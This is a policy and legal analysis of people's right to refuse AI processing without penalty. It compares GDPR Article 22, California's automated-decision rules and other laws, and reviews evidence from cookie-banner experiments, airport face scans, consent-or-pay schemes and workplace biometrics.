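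Even if an AI were much more accurate than a doctor, that alone would not justify denying patients the right to refuse it, because they usually bear the risk themselves. We let competent adults refuse surgery that would save their lives, so it would be odd to forbid them a slightly less accurate diagnosis. Accuracy is a much stronger objection to refusal when errors harm other people.

### What refusing costs other people

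Human alternatives also cost money. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients, an AI assessment costs 10 and a human one costs 60. If 50 patients refuse the AI, the clinic must cover an extra 2,500. It could charge each of them 50 or add 2.50 to everyone's bill. If half the patients refused, sharing the cost would add 25 to every bill, and patients who accepted the AI could reasonably complain.

If refusers are charged, only the well-off may be able to refuse. Levesque (2024) calls it "analog privilege" when elites get human service and everyone else gets automated systems. Spreading the cost doesn't fully prevent this. Huq expects wealth and social class to predict who appeals to a human, so poorer patients could end up helping to pay for richer patients' doctors.

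Refusal is hardest to allow when the people with most to gain from it are the ones a check is meant to catch. A thief with a stolen card would gladly opt out of fraud detection. An institution can often deal with this by offering a human check that is just as strict, though not always:

- In fraud detection, a bank can't have staff read millions of payments before they go through. It can reasonably limit refusal and offer human review when the system blocks a payment.
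- In security screening, officers can search a passenger by hand. An airport can therefore allow refusal if the search is equally thorough and there are enough officers to do it.
- In exams, an invigilator in the room can replace AI monitoring. Marking is more difficult, because other candidates lose out if refusers get a more lenient marker. The exam board would have to hold human and AI markers to the same standard.

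Statutes contain their own exceptions, but the ones here exist because people can't use a right over their own affairs to shift risks onto others.

### Which arguments reach refusal at no cost?

A right to refuse means that nobody may impose AI processing on a person. A right to refuse without penalty also requires someone to provide a human alternative. Temsah and colleagues similarly distinguish a negative claim to be free of unwanted AI from a positive claim on an institution's staff, time and money. They consider the negative claim much stronger.

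| Argument | What it supports | Does it reach refusal without penalty? |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's role in forming values | Right to refuse, with exceptions | Yes, where such discussion is part of proper care |
| Bias and opacity | Right to refuse until there is good evidence for people like the patient | Yes, if the provider should have obtained that evidence |
| Effects on society | Right to refuse, with exceptions | Not by itself |
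| Autonomy and pluralism | Right to refuse, with exceptions | It rules out punishment, but not every extra cost |
| Answerability, reciprocity and role-reversibility | Human decisions in some serious cases | Yes, in those cases |
| Value of contesting errors | Human review afterwards | Only for the review |
| Huq's case for better systems | Testing and audits, with no individual right to a human | No |

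None of these arguments supports an absolute right. Tasioulas expects the answer to vary from one use of AI to another, and Susienka claims a right to a human decision only in some high-stakes cases.

The arguments from dignity give the strongest support for refusal without penalty. If a defendant has a right to a human judge, a court that charged her extra for one would be penalizing her by Wertheimer's test, because she would be paying for something she was already owed. These arguments may support more than an opt-out. If a judge must be someone who could stand in the defendant's place, the court should provide a human judge without waiting for her to ask.

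Bias can also support a claim to a free alternative, because a patient shouldn't have to pay for a developer's failure to test its model on people like her. Someone who refuses because of AI's effects on society has a weaker claim, because even if her reasons are good, they don't show why other patients should pay for her to act on them.

Temsah and colleagues say that refusing AI should not disadvantage patients or reduce their appropriate care, but that institutions need not run a full parallel service without AI. Without such a service, a clinic can protect patients who refuse only while it has enough doctors who can work without the model. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, another 2026 paper, holds that a right to refuse is meaningful only when a clinically reasonable alternative exists. A clinic that promises not to penalise patients who refuse therefore has to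 keep some of its doctors practised at working without AI, even if few patients ask for them.

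## What does the law say about refusing and about punishing refusal?

Many laws let people ask for a human after an AI has rejected them. Fewer let people refuse beforehand, and very few forbid organisations from treating people worse for refusing. Most of these laws cover only decisions, so they do little for an applicant who dislikes talking to an AI interviewer if a human recruiter studies the answers and makes the decision.

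### The European prohibition and its exceptions

The best-known rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal effects on them or affects them about as seriously, such as the rejection of a loan application. An organisation may still make such a decision in three cases:

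- The decision is necessary for entering into or carrying out a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and sets safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

Lawyers long disagreed about whether this right is a prohibition or only a right to object, which would make it an opt-out. The EU's Court of Justice settled the question in December 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. It held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anyone invokes it. An organisation that relies on consent must therefore ask people to opt in. One that relies on a contract doesn't have to ask, and the person gets only human review afterwards.

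The SCHUFA case also widened what counts as a decision. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could have been left without protection, because SCHUFA would not have made the decision and the bank did not know how the score worked. The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells AI interviews, if recruiters almost always follow its scores. But Article 22 does not apply if a recruiter seriously weighs the score against other evidence.

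The GDPR comes closest to banning penalties for refusal in recital 42, one of the introductory passages that guide how courts read the law. Consent is not free under this recital if the person cannot refuse or withdraw it "without detriment". This protects refusers only indirectly. Suppose an employer asks applicants to consent to AI screening and drops everyone who says no. The applicants who said yes had no free choice, so their consent is invalid and the employer screened them unlawfully. But the recital doesn't entitle those who refused to an interview. It also doesn't apply to an employer that relies on the contract exception, because that employer never asked for consent.

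Not every charge counts as a detriment. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court held that users must be able to refuse data processing that a service doesn't need and still use the service. It added that the company could offer them an equivalent version "if necessary for an appropriate fee", but it didn't say how to calculate the fee.

### The proposal to loosen Article 22

The contract exception covers only automated decisions that are "necessary". Under European regulators' guidance, an automated decision is not necessary if a less intrusive method would work, and a human decision is often such a method. The regulators accept automation where an employer receives tens of thousands of applications for one post, but an employer with thirty applicants would struggle to justify it.

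In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing this as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. Under the proposal, an organisation could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. The Commission also proposed replacing the wording about a right with a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed.

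The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, released its first draft, *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), in February. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to Article 22. But the amendment returned in April in a milder form. According to the Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note to the national delegations, the new draft kept the prohibition and its limited exemptions, but a recital would make clear that a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if automation is not the only way to make it.

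The May draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), added that an organisation with several equally effective automated systems should choose the less intrusive one. This comparison covers only automated systems and leaves out human decisions. In practice, the draft would make it harder to refuse beforehand but keep the right to human intervention afterwards.

Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), from the other side of the debate, also objects to this method of reform. It argues that the Council "trims the statute, fattens the recitals" and so leaves more power with regulators who, in its view, already read the law too strictly. For Article 22, that could help people who refuse AI processing, since a regulator may read a recital narrowly.

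It is unclear how much of the change has survived. In June, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026) listed the draft's GDPR simplifications without mentioning Article 22. The Council announced its agreed position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (2026), an account of that position from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, covers personal data, AI training and cookies but not automated decisions.

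Negotiations on the final law can't start until the European Parliament has a position too. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects that in February 2027 and reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's text. Members of the Parliament still have a lot to settle. The privacy campaign group noyb analysed more than 1,000 proposed amendments on privacy alone for its *Ranking*. In LDH's *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026), a coalition was still urging legislators on 19 November not to sacrifice citizens' rights. The original Article 22 therefore still applies in December 2026.

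### California's opt-out

California's rules go further on paper because they combine an opt-out with a ban on retaliation. The state's privacy regulator, the CPPA, set them out in its *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), and businesses that already use automated decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules cover significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare, but not insurance. They don't apply to government offices or many non-profits, which don't count as businesses.

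A lender that wants an AI to approve or reject loan applications must give each applicant a notice before collecting data for this purpose. The notice must explain what the AI will decide, how it works and how to opt out. It must also state that the lender may not retaliate and describe how the lender will decide applications from people who opt out. Without that description, applicants can't compare the AI process with the alternative. A lender that has no human process can't honestly provide that description.

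The rules also limit how difficult a lender can make opting out. The lender must offer at least two ways to opt out, and they must be easy and take few steps. It can't make applicants open an account or formally verify their identity, and a cookie banner is not enough by itself. If an applicant opts out before the processing starts, the lender must not use the AI to assess her. If she opts out later, the lender has 15 business days to stop. It must then normally wait a year before asking her to reconsider. However, the rules set no explicit limit on how much longer the human route may take.

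The right is narrower than the regulator first planned. The CPPA's *Draft Text of Regulations* (2024) also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, for example by supplying a score that is a key factor in it. The agency later modified the definition, and the board adopted the final version in July 2025, according to the CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*. The definition now covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. In its replies to public comments, the CPPA defended the narrower definition as focusing on the riskier uses, those without human involvement.

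A business can't avoid the definition just by having someone click "approve". The reviewer must know how to interpret the AI's output, must analyse it along with other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision. But if an employer's recruiter does all this, applicants have no right under these rules to refuse AI scoring.

### The human-appeal exception

A business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. The reviewer must consider whatever the person submits, and the appeal must be easy to make. The business chooses which to offer, so people have a right to refuse only if the business finds the opt-out more convenient than an appeal.

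Appeals will often create less work for staff than opt-outs. In an invented example, the lender's AI assesses 1,000 people and rejects 300. Staff would have to decide 100 applications if a tenth of all applicants opted out beforehand, but review only 30 if a tenth of the rejected applicants appealed. Appeals are likely to be fewer in practice too, because people whom the AI approves have little reason to appeal.

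A good appeal may be worth more than an opt-out to someone who only worries about a wrong rejection, since she gets two chances at approval. It doesn't help someone who objects to the processing itself. Appeals can also be harder to use than opt-outs, because the business must verify the identity of a person who appeals, which it can't do for an opt-out. The business normally has 45 days to respond, with a possible extension to 90, and by then a flat or a job may have gone to someone else.

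Under a separate exception, employers don't have to offer an opt-out from AI that they use solely to assess how well applicants would do the job, provided that the AI works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. Colleges have the same exception for admissions, and a similar one covers AI that allocates work or sets pay. An employer that meets these conditions doesn't have to offer an appeal either, but it must tell applicants which exception it is using. So a Californian applicant facing a fully automated AI interview may learn from the notice that she can't refuse.

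### What California counts as retaliation

People who do have the opt-out are broadly protected from retaliation, and the business may not treat them differently for using it. The underlying statute mentions denying a service, charging more and providing lower quality, and it specifically protects job applicants and employees.

One large exception allows a business to charge different prices if the difference is reasonably related to the value of the customer's data. In the regulations' example, a music service lets only customers who pay $5 a month opt out of the sale of their data. This is discriminatory unless the $5 is reasonably related to what the data is worth to the business. A business that can't make a good-faith estimate of that value may not charge the difference.

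This gives refusers a firmer baseline than the European "appropriate fee", but it was designed for the sale of data and fits automated decisions badly. If a clinic spends 50 more on a refuser's human assessment, most of that goes to staff time, which has little to do with the value of her data. So on a plain reading, the exception doesn't let the clinic charge her the 50.

California will also produce some of the missing figures on refusal. Businesses that handle the data of at least ten million consumers a year must publish how many requests to opt out of automated decisions they received, complied with and denied. These totals won't show who refused or what happened to them afterwards.

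### Other models

Colorado's SB 26-189, passed in May 2026, offers human review after an adverse outcome but no opt-out. The state's older privacy law lets consumers opt out of some automated profiling, but it excludes job applicants.

The United Kingdom has moved in the same direction. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22, which the UK had inherited from the EU. Organisations may now make most solely automated decisions without meeting one of the article's three exceptions, although strict limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decision and let them obtain human intervention and contest the result.

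New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use an automated hiring tool to have it audited for bias and to notify candidates at least ten business days beforehand. The notice must allow candidates to request an alternative selection process, but the city's implementing rules state that employers don't have to provide one. An employer can therefore refuse a candidate who asks for a human, and her request will have revealed that she would rather avoid the tool.

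Since 2024, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act has given people an explicit right to refuse fully automated decisions that significantly affect their rights or duties. When someone refuses, the organisation must either not apply the decision or process the case again with human involvement, unless it has a just reason not to. The right does not apply if the decision rests on the person's consent, a contract or another law. Those grounds cover most loans and many jobs, so people can often demand only an explanation.

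Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law lets people refuse decisions made solely by automated means if these have a major effect on their rights and interests. Article 16 forbids a business to deny someone a product or service because she withholds or withdraws consent to the use of her data, unless the data is necessary to provide it. This ban doesn't clearly cover a business that penalizes her by making her wait longer instead.

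An EU directive on financial services sold at a distance is unusual because it deals with talking to a machine. Since June 2026, customers of firms that use online tools such as chatbots or automated advice have had a right to reach a human before they sign a contract, and in justified cases afterwards, without having to show that a machine has made a decision about them. The directive sets no maximum waiting time, so a bank that keeps customers waiting 40 minutes may still comply, depending on how strictly national authorities apply it.

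| Law | Right to refuse | Human alternative | Ban on penalty | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, GDPR Article 22 | Yes | Intervention after the decision | Indirect, through the rules on consent | Contract, law, explicit consent |
| EU, online financial services | Right to a human instead of an online tool | Yes, on request | None stated | After signing, only in justified cases |
| UK, 2025 Act | Mostly no | Intervention after the decision | None for refusal | Stricter rules for sensitive data |
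| California | Yes | Notice must describe it | Yes, apart from price differences tied to the value of data | Human appeal, hiring and admissions, work and pay |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | No | Review after an adverse outcome | None for refusal | Not applicable |
| New York City | Right to ask only | Employer decides | None for refusal | Not applicable |
| South Korea | Yes | Reprocessing with a human, or decision not applied | No denial of service for withholding optional data | Consent, contract, law |
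| China | Yes, for major effects | Not specified | No denial of service for withholding consent | Data the service needs |

### Is it unlawful to draw a conclusion from a refusal?

Suppose an applicant asks for a human interviewer and gets one promptly. The recruiter suspects that people who avoid the AI have something to hide, so he marks her down, and she sees only a rejection. None of the laws in the table expressly forbids him to draw that conclusion. US polygraph law, by contrast, expressly bars most private employers from rejecting applicants who refuse a lie-detector test.

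California comes closest to prohibiting penalties for refusal. Its regulations cover treating a consumer differently "because" she exercised a right, so if a recruiter gives an applicant a lower mark because she opted out, it looks like retaliation. The law is less clear when a model learns from past data that people who refuse tend to leave their jobs sooner, and ranks her lower because she refused, though nobody intends to punish her. The wording seems wide enough to include this, but courts have not yet tested it because the compliance date is still ahead.

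The ban has a serious gap in hiring, where adverse inference may matter most. It protects people who exercise a right under Californian privacy law. If the employer is exempt from offering an opt-out, an applicant who asks for a human anyway isn't exercising such a right, so the ban probably doesn't protect her. She would be better protected if she needed a human interviewer because of a disability, since US disability law forbids retaliation against people who request an accommodation.

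California also limits how businesses use their records of privacy requests. They must keep these records for at least two years and may use them only to comply with the rules and improve how they do so. An employer therefore can't feed its log of opt-outs into a hiring model. But the model's other data can still reveal that an applicant refused an AI interview if everyone who accepted has a score and she has none.

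European law supports similar arguments. The GDPR requires organisations to use data fairly and for the purpose for which they collected it. An employer that records a refusal in order to book a human interviewer, and then uses it to judge the applicant's character, would struggle to meet either requirement. If the employer relied on consent, giving the applicant a lower mark for refusing would also be a detriment. These arguments are good, but they rest on general principles and apply to information that is processed by computer or kept in a file, so they largely don't cover a recruiter's unrecorded hunch.

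People who refuse will also find it hard to prove what happened. California gives people a right to learn how an automated system reached a decision about them, but that doesn't help someone who opted out and was then assessed by a human. She can ask for the personal information the employer holds about her, which the state's attorney general concluded in 2022 includes inferences the business has generated. If the recruiter wrote that she "avoids technology", she may be able to see that note.

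Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed a more direct remedy in their 2019 article "A Right to Reasonable Inferences". They argued that European data protection law controls the data organisations collect much better than the conclusions organisations draw from it. In one case they discuss, the Court of Justice held that applicants for residence permits had no right of access to the legal analysis in their files, because the analysis was not personal data. The Court later took a broader view of personal data in a case about exam scripts, but it did not give candidates a right to correct their answers or have them marked again.

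Their proposed right would cover high-risk inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage someone's reputation, or that are hard to verify and feed into important decisions. The organisation would have to justify three things before using one:

- why the data is an acceptable basis for the inference
- why the inference is relevant and acceptable for this decision
- whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable

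The person could then challenge an inference she thought unreasonable.

The recruiter's suspicion would probably fail on reliability, since he has no evidence for it. The model's prediction is harder to challenge, because if refusers do leave sooner, the employer could show that it is relevant and reliable. The refuser would then have to win on the test's first point, by arguing that her use of a legal right is not an acceptable basis for judging her, however well it predicts. Wachter and Mittelstadt's test allows that argument, but a regulator or court would still have to accept it. She would not need the argument if a statute explicitly prohibited using refusal as evidence.

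## What have consent schemes shown about how free people are to refuse?

California's opt-out from automated decisions is too new to show how many people will use it, but other consent schemes have run for years. Websites ask visitors to accept tracking, US airports let travellers decline a face scan, and patients in England can keep their records out of research. Few of these schemes involve an AI evaluating anyone, and people are often refusing only a use of their data. Still, an applicant who wants a human interviewer could face the same obstacles. She may not find the opt-out button, she may have to pay to refuse, or the person asking for her consent may be her boss.

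### What an extra click does

The best experiments are about cookie banners. Cookies are small files that a website stores on a visitor's device, often so that advertisers can track them. Many banners show an "accept all" button straight away and put "reject all" on a second screen. In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) measured how much difference the second screen makes.

The researchers had 563 US adults install a browser extension that displayed the study's own consent banners and, where it could, passed each choice on to the website. The participants first visited 20 assigned sites, then browsed as usual for a week. At each new site the extension picked one of six banner designs at random, so the same person might see a reject button on one site and have to look for it on the next.

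| Banner and choice | Assigned sites | Ordinary browsing |
|---|---|---|
| All options shown: accepted all | 65% | 61% |
| All options shown: rejected all | 24% | 14% |
| All options shown: closed the banner | 8% | 22% |
| Reject button hidden: rejected all | about 6% | about 5% |
| Accept button hidden: accepted all | about 19% | about 18% |

Hiding the reject button behind "Cookie Settings" cut rejections by about three quarters on the assigned sites and two thirds in ordinary browsing, even though the obstacle was tiny. People spent an average of 7.3 seconds on a banner with all the options, and going through the settings added roughly four more. The settings page had no cookies selected by default, which made refusing easy.

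Friction also stopped people from agreeing. When the researchers hid the accept button instead, acceptance on the assigned sites fell from 65% to about 19%. Many participants probably had no strong view about cookies and chose whichever option was easiest to reach. A job applicant has more at stake, and might well click through a second screen to avoid an interview she dreads. But she may have to email a recruiter, wait for a reply and worry about how her request looks, which is much more than four seconds' work.

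Changing the colour or order of the buttons moved acceptance by less than four percentage points, so a regulator with limited time should count the steps needed to refuse before checking the colours.

Earlier experiments found larger effects on acceptance. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020) compared banners with and without a "reject all" button on the first page, showing each participant both kinds. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on internet privacy rules, reports that removing the button raised consent by 20 to 30 percentage points. In Farronato and colleagues' experiment, acceptance rose by only 8 points on assigned sites and 5 in ordinary browsing. One likely reason for the smaller increase is that their banner had an X in the corner, so people who couldn't see a reject button could close it.

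In a study by Farronato and colleagues, 52.2% of participants believed that closing a cookie banner rejected cookies, but most US websites treat closing it as acceptance. After adjusting for these beliefs, the researchers estimated that about 30% of people meant to reject cookies in both parts of the study. In ordinary browsing, only 14% clicked the reject button, even when it was in plain view, so counting clicks would have missed about half the people who wanted to refuse.

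A survey in which customers say they felt in control is weak evidence that they could easily have refused. *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025) reports two experiments, one with designs that favoured agreeing and one with designs that favoured refusing. People agreed in around nine cases out of ten in the first experiment and in 53.2% of cases in the second. Yet in both, participants reported slightly more control, not less, when the design obstructed one of their options.

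Refusing cookies mostly works when people manage to do it. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* (2026) counted an average of 50.6 cookies per site after accepting and 12.8 after rejecting. Sites had already set about 12.7 before the visitor clicked anything, so rejecting stopped new cookies but did little about those already there. A similar problem could arise with an AI interview if the employer's software scores an applicant's CV before she can object.

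Farronato and colleagues think the best remedy is to ask people once, in their browser, instead of at every site. In their survey, 62.4% of participants preferred this. The 2026 version of *Designing Consent* estimates that browser-level controls would improve welfare 150% more than a ban on manipulative designs, mainly because people would save time. A job seeker who applies to fifty employers would also save effort if she could ask for human interviewers once, though every employer would then see her request.

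If websites keep asking for consent one by one, the best design under the researchers' model shows every option and treats a closed banner as acceptance, because most participants wanted to accept. The same reasoning could support making a human the default in customer service, where most customers say they would rather deal with a person.

### Opt-outs that people don't hear about

Face scans at US airports are closer to AI processing, because a model compares each traveller's face with a stored photo or the photo on their ID. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, has told travellers that they can decline the scan, have an officer check their ID instead and keep their place in the queue, so its stated policy lets them refuse without penalty.

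Travellers can opt out of a face scan only if they know they have that option. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the face scans that US border officials use for international passengers. It found that signs were not consistently on display and gave limited information on how to opt out. At Las Vegas airport, its staff saw two signs that gave different periods for keeping US citizens' photos.

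The Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against harmful uses of AI, surveyed travellers about the TSA's checkpoints for its 2025 report *Comply to Fly?*. Most respondents said that officers had not told them the scan was optional, and some who declined it described hostile treatment. People who had a bad experience were probably more likely to respond, so the survey can't establish how common hostility is. But its results are consistent with the official review's finding that an opt-out can exist in policy without being available in practice to the people it is for.

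Even a traveller who knows the rule has to speak up in front of an officer and a queue of people with flights to catch. A cookie banner involves no such embarrassment, yet four seconds of extra effort deterred most people who would otherwise have refused. A sign doesn't remove the difficulty of speaking up, but an officer could reduce it by asking each traveller, in the same tone, which kind of check she would like.

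England's National Data Opt-out shows how much publicity affects the number of people who refuse. Since 2018, patients have been able to stop the health service from using their confidential records for research and planning. Just under 3% had opted out by the spring of 2021. The health service then announced that it would collect records from family doctors on a larger scale than before, and campaigners and newspapers told people how to object. More than a million people opted out that June, and the opt-out rate passed 5%.

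People had now heard about the opt-out and had a specific plan to object to, but opting out had not become much easier and carried the same consequences as before. Some of the new refusers may have changed their minds about sharing data, but many had probably never considered the matter. The 3% opt-out rate in early 2021 was therefore poor evidence that the other 97% of patients were content.

The National Data Opt-out avoids a penalty in care by separating the use people refuse from the service they need. It covers only research and planning, so doctors and nurses treating a patient can still see her records. An insurer or clinic could do the same for optional data by letting people use its chatbot without having their conversations used to train models. This separation is much harder when AI provides the service itself. A patient who refuses an AI diagnosis needs someone else to make one,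 and the opt-out doesn't help her get one because it doesn't cover her own care.

The effect of defaults is even clearer among website owners, who can add a machine-readable signal telling AI developers not to train on their content. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked 3.4 million sites in five countries. When a platform or hosting company switched the signal on by default, 60% to 95% of its sites carried it, compared with at most 2.1% when owners had to switch it on themselves.

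These defaults accounted for 78% of all opt-outs on the Czech list of sites and 71% on the Slovak one, compared with 15% to 20% in Poland, Hungary and Germany. The lists leave out many sites that block the crawler used to compile them, which exaggerates the role of defaults. In a random sample of Slovak domains, the share was only 30%. Still, thousands of apparent refusals on the Czech web come from one e-commerce platform's default setting, and we can't tell how many shop owners know about it.

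### Paying to refuse

A fee can discourage people from refusing even when they can find the button to do so. In November 2023 Meta began offering European users of Facebook and Instagram a choice between agreeing to personalised advertising and paying for a version without ads. Lawyers call this "consent or pay". The subscription started at €9.99 a month on the web and €12.99 on phones.

Very few people pay under consent-or-pay schemes. The campaign group noyb has cited the head of a company that runs them for publishers, who said that 99.9% of visitors agree to tracking when the alternative costs €1.99 a month. noyb compared this with surveys in which 3% to 10% of people wanted personalised ads. noyb campaigns against these schemes, and the executive's figure doesn't come from an experiment. But in Farronato and colleagues' study, 14% to 24% of people rejected tracking when the option was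 free and visible. The gap is so large that differences between the websites probably don't fully explain it.

European regulators responded by asking for a third option. In April 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, said that large platforms would in most cases not obtain valid consent if users could only agree or pay a fee. It suggested a free version with less intrusive advertising. A year later the European Commission fined Meta €200 million for its original offer under the EU's competition rules for large platforms. By then Meta had cut the price to €5.99 on the web and introduced less personalised ads. In December 2025 the Commission announced that Meta would give users a new choice between fully personalised and less personalised advertising from January 2026.

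The UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has been more willing to accept a fee. In its January 2025 guidance, the ICO told companies to consider their power over users, whether the fee is appropriate and whether the paid and free versions are equivalent. Meta later launched a British subscription from £2.99 a month on the web, and the ICO welcomed the lower price.

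A lower fee makes refusing cheaper, whereas the European approach gives people who can't pay another option. That approach could work for AI processing too. A clinic that can't afford a full human alternative for everyone might let patients refuse an AI diagnosis while still using software to book their appointments. But organizations can use a middle option as an excuse not to let people refuse completely.

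### When a discount rewards those who agree

Car insurance offers better evidence on what happens to people who turn down a discount. The economists Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman studied a voluntary monitoring programme at a large US insurer in their 2021 paper *Buying Data from Consumers*. Drivers who joined let the insurer track them for a limited time, and those who drove well could pay less afterwards. Safer drivers were more likely to join, and those who joined became 30% safer during the monitoring.

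Unlike in the invented example of an insurer with 100 drivers, monitoring here prevented accidents as well as sorting drivers, so lower claims could pay for part of the discount. The 30% figure applies only to drivers who chose to be monitored, and only while the monitoring lasted. Drivers who would rather refuse might respond differently to monitoring.

Only a minority of drivers joined the monitoring scheme, even though many more could have saved money. Jin and Vasserman attribute this to large frictions, which can include a dislike of being watched and the hassle of taking part. Many careful drivers therefore stayed in the unmonitored group, which kept its average cost down. Because of this and competition from rival insurers, prices for those who refused did not spiral upwards.

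Refusers were thus partly protected by other people's reluctance to be monitored. If monitoring became effortless, perhaps because the car already recorded everything, more of the careful drivers would accept it, and refusers' prices could rise as they did in the invented example.

Jin and Vasserman also used their model to estimate that if the insurer had to share its monitoring data with competitors, fewer drivers would join and consumers would be worse off. The insurer would have less reason to pay for data its rivals could use. Rules that seem to weaken a company's hold over data can also change what it offers people for agreeing.

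### How large can an incentive be?

American employers often reward staff who join wellness programmes, which can involve medical tests or questions about health. Disability law allows such questions only if taking part is voluntary. In 2016 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces that law, decided that a programme could offer an incentive of up to 30% of the cost of an individual's health insurance and still be voluntary.

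Suppose the insurance costs 6,000 a year and an employee pays 1,200 of that. Under the rule, her employer could charge her another 1,800 if she refused to share her medical history, so she would pay 3,000. A well-paid manager could afford to refuse, but a cleaner might have to hand over the information.

AARP, an organisation for older Americans, sued the EEOC. In August 2017 a federal judge ruled in *AARP v. EEOC* that the agency had not adequately explained why employees' choice was still voluntary with a 30% incentive. He later struck down the rule with effect from January 2019. In January 2021 the EEOC proposed allowing only trivial rewards for many programmes, such as a water bottle or a modest gift card, but it withdrew the proposal the following month.

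The judge objected that the agency had picked a number without good evidence of how it would affect the people who would have to pay it. He did not say how large an incentive may be, so the case does not set a limit below 30%. His objection would also apply to an employer that gave staff a bonus for accepting AI evaluation and called their acceptance voluntary because the bonus was under some fixed percentage.

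The EEOC's limit covered both rewards for taking part and surcharges for refusing. The baseline test classes surcharges, but not genuine discounts, as penalties. But an employee who is short of money feels a $1,800 difference either way, so limiting both makes sense if the aim is to keep her agreement voluntary.

### When the cheaper option is hidden

Microsoft added its AI assistant, Copilot, to its home subscriptions for Word, Excel and other programs, and in Australia it raised the annual price of the Personal plan from A$109 to A$159. Customers could refuse Copilot and keep their old features at the old price by switching to a "Classic" plan. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission took Microsoft to court in October 2025, alleging that it hid this option from about 2.7 million people.

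According to the ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*, Microsoft sent subscribers two emails and published a blog post about the change without mentioning the Classic plan. Subscribers could find the plan only by selecting "Cancel subscription" and continuing to the next page. Someone who relied on the software for work would be unlikely to select that option out of curiosity. The regulator alleges that Microsoft deliberately concealed the plan to keep more people on the higher-priced one.

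Customers who switched to the Classic plan faced no price penalty, because they paid no more than before. Others may have believed that refusing Copilot meant losing Word. They could have agreed because of a false belief about the alternative, like the bank manager who doesn't know that the robber's gun is empty. An extra product feature is less serious than being evaluated by an AI, but an employer could hide the option of a human interview in the same way, by mentioning it only to applicants who start to withdraw.

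Microsoft conceded soon afterwards that it "could have been clearer", according to iTnews' *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle*. It offered refunds to eligible subscribers who switched. The number who accepted would be a useful measure of how many people had wanted to refuse, but iTnews gave no figure. The Australian court does not appear to have ruled yet, so the claim that Microsoft misled customers remains an allegation.

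Regulators elsewhere have reacted differently to the same practice. Gelling (2025), in *Microsoft 365 price hike was misleading, alleges Australian regulator*, reports that New Zealand's Commerce Commission chose not to investigate a complaint. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an investigation in July 2026. In *Microsoft* (2026), the CMA stresses that it has made no finding and promises an update by the end of the year. British customers pay £84.99 a year with Copilot and £59.99 without it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises*. New customers can't opt out by choosing the cheaper plan.

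### When the employer is asking

Serco Leisure, which runs British leisure centres, used face and fingerprint scans to record when its staff came to work. In February 2024 the ICO ordered the company and several associated trusts to stop. The scanning had affected more than 2,000 employees at 38 sites.

Serco Leisure had not clearly offered its staff an alternative to clocking in with biometric scans, and had presented the scans as a requirement for getting paid. The ICO concluded that employees were unlikely to feel able to say no, because of the imbalance of power between them and their employer. It also thought that less intrusive methods, such as ID cards or fobs, could have been used to record attendance. The company had to stop using the scans for attendance and destroy any biometric data that it had no legal duty to keep.

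A better-designed form might not have been enough, because a worker who knows how to opt out may still not do so if her manager decides her shifts. The ICO's order addresses this by removing the scan for everyone, so nobody has to object. That remedy suits a time clock, where a fob works about as well, but it would be harder to justify for an AI system that gave staff something many of them wanted.

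Unlike employees, job applicants can walk away without losing an existing income. But an applicant who needs work may find it just as hard to object, and she knows less than an employee about how the company treats people who do. We can't tell from the Serco case how many people would refuse if they felt safe, because the ICO based its conclusion on the employment relationship and the lack of an alternative, not on an experiment.

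### When refusing costs nothing

*Towards Designing for Resilience* (Romero Lauro, Gautam and Kotturi, 2026) describes a small project in Pittsburgh without these obstacles. The researchers introduced BizChat, an AI tool that helps small business owners write business plans, at workshops in a makerspace, a shared workspace with tools and support for local entrepreneurs. To study how people used it, they asked each user for permission to collect data through a window on the screen.

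The window offered "Opt in", "Opt out" and a link to learn more. People who opted out could still use every part of BizChat, and the researchers reminded them that opting out would not affect their access to the tool or the workshops. Users could change their minds later. Of the 48 users, 18 (37.5%) opted out.

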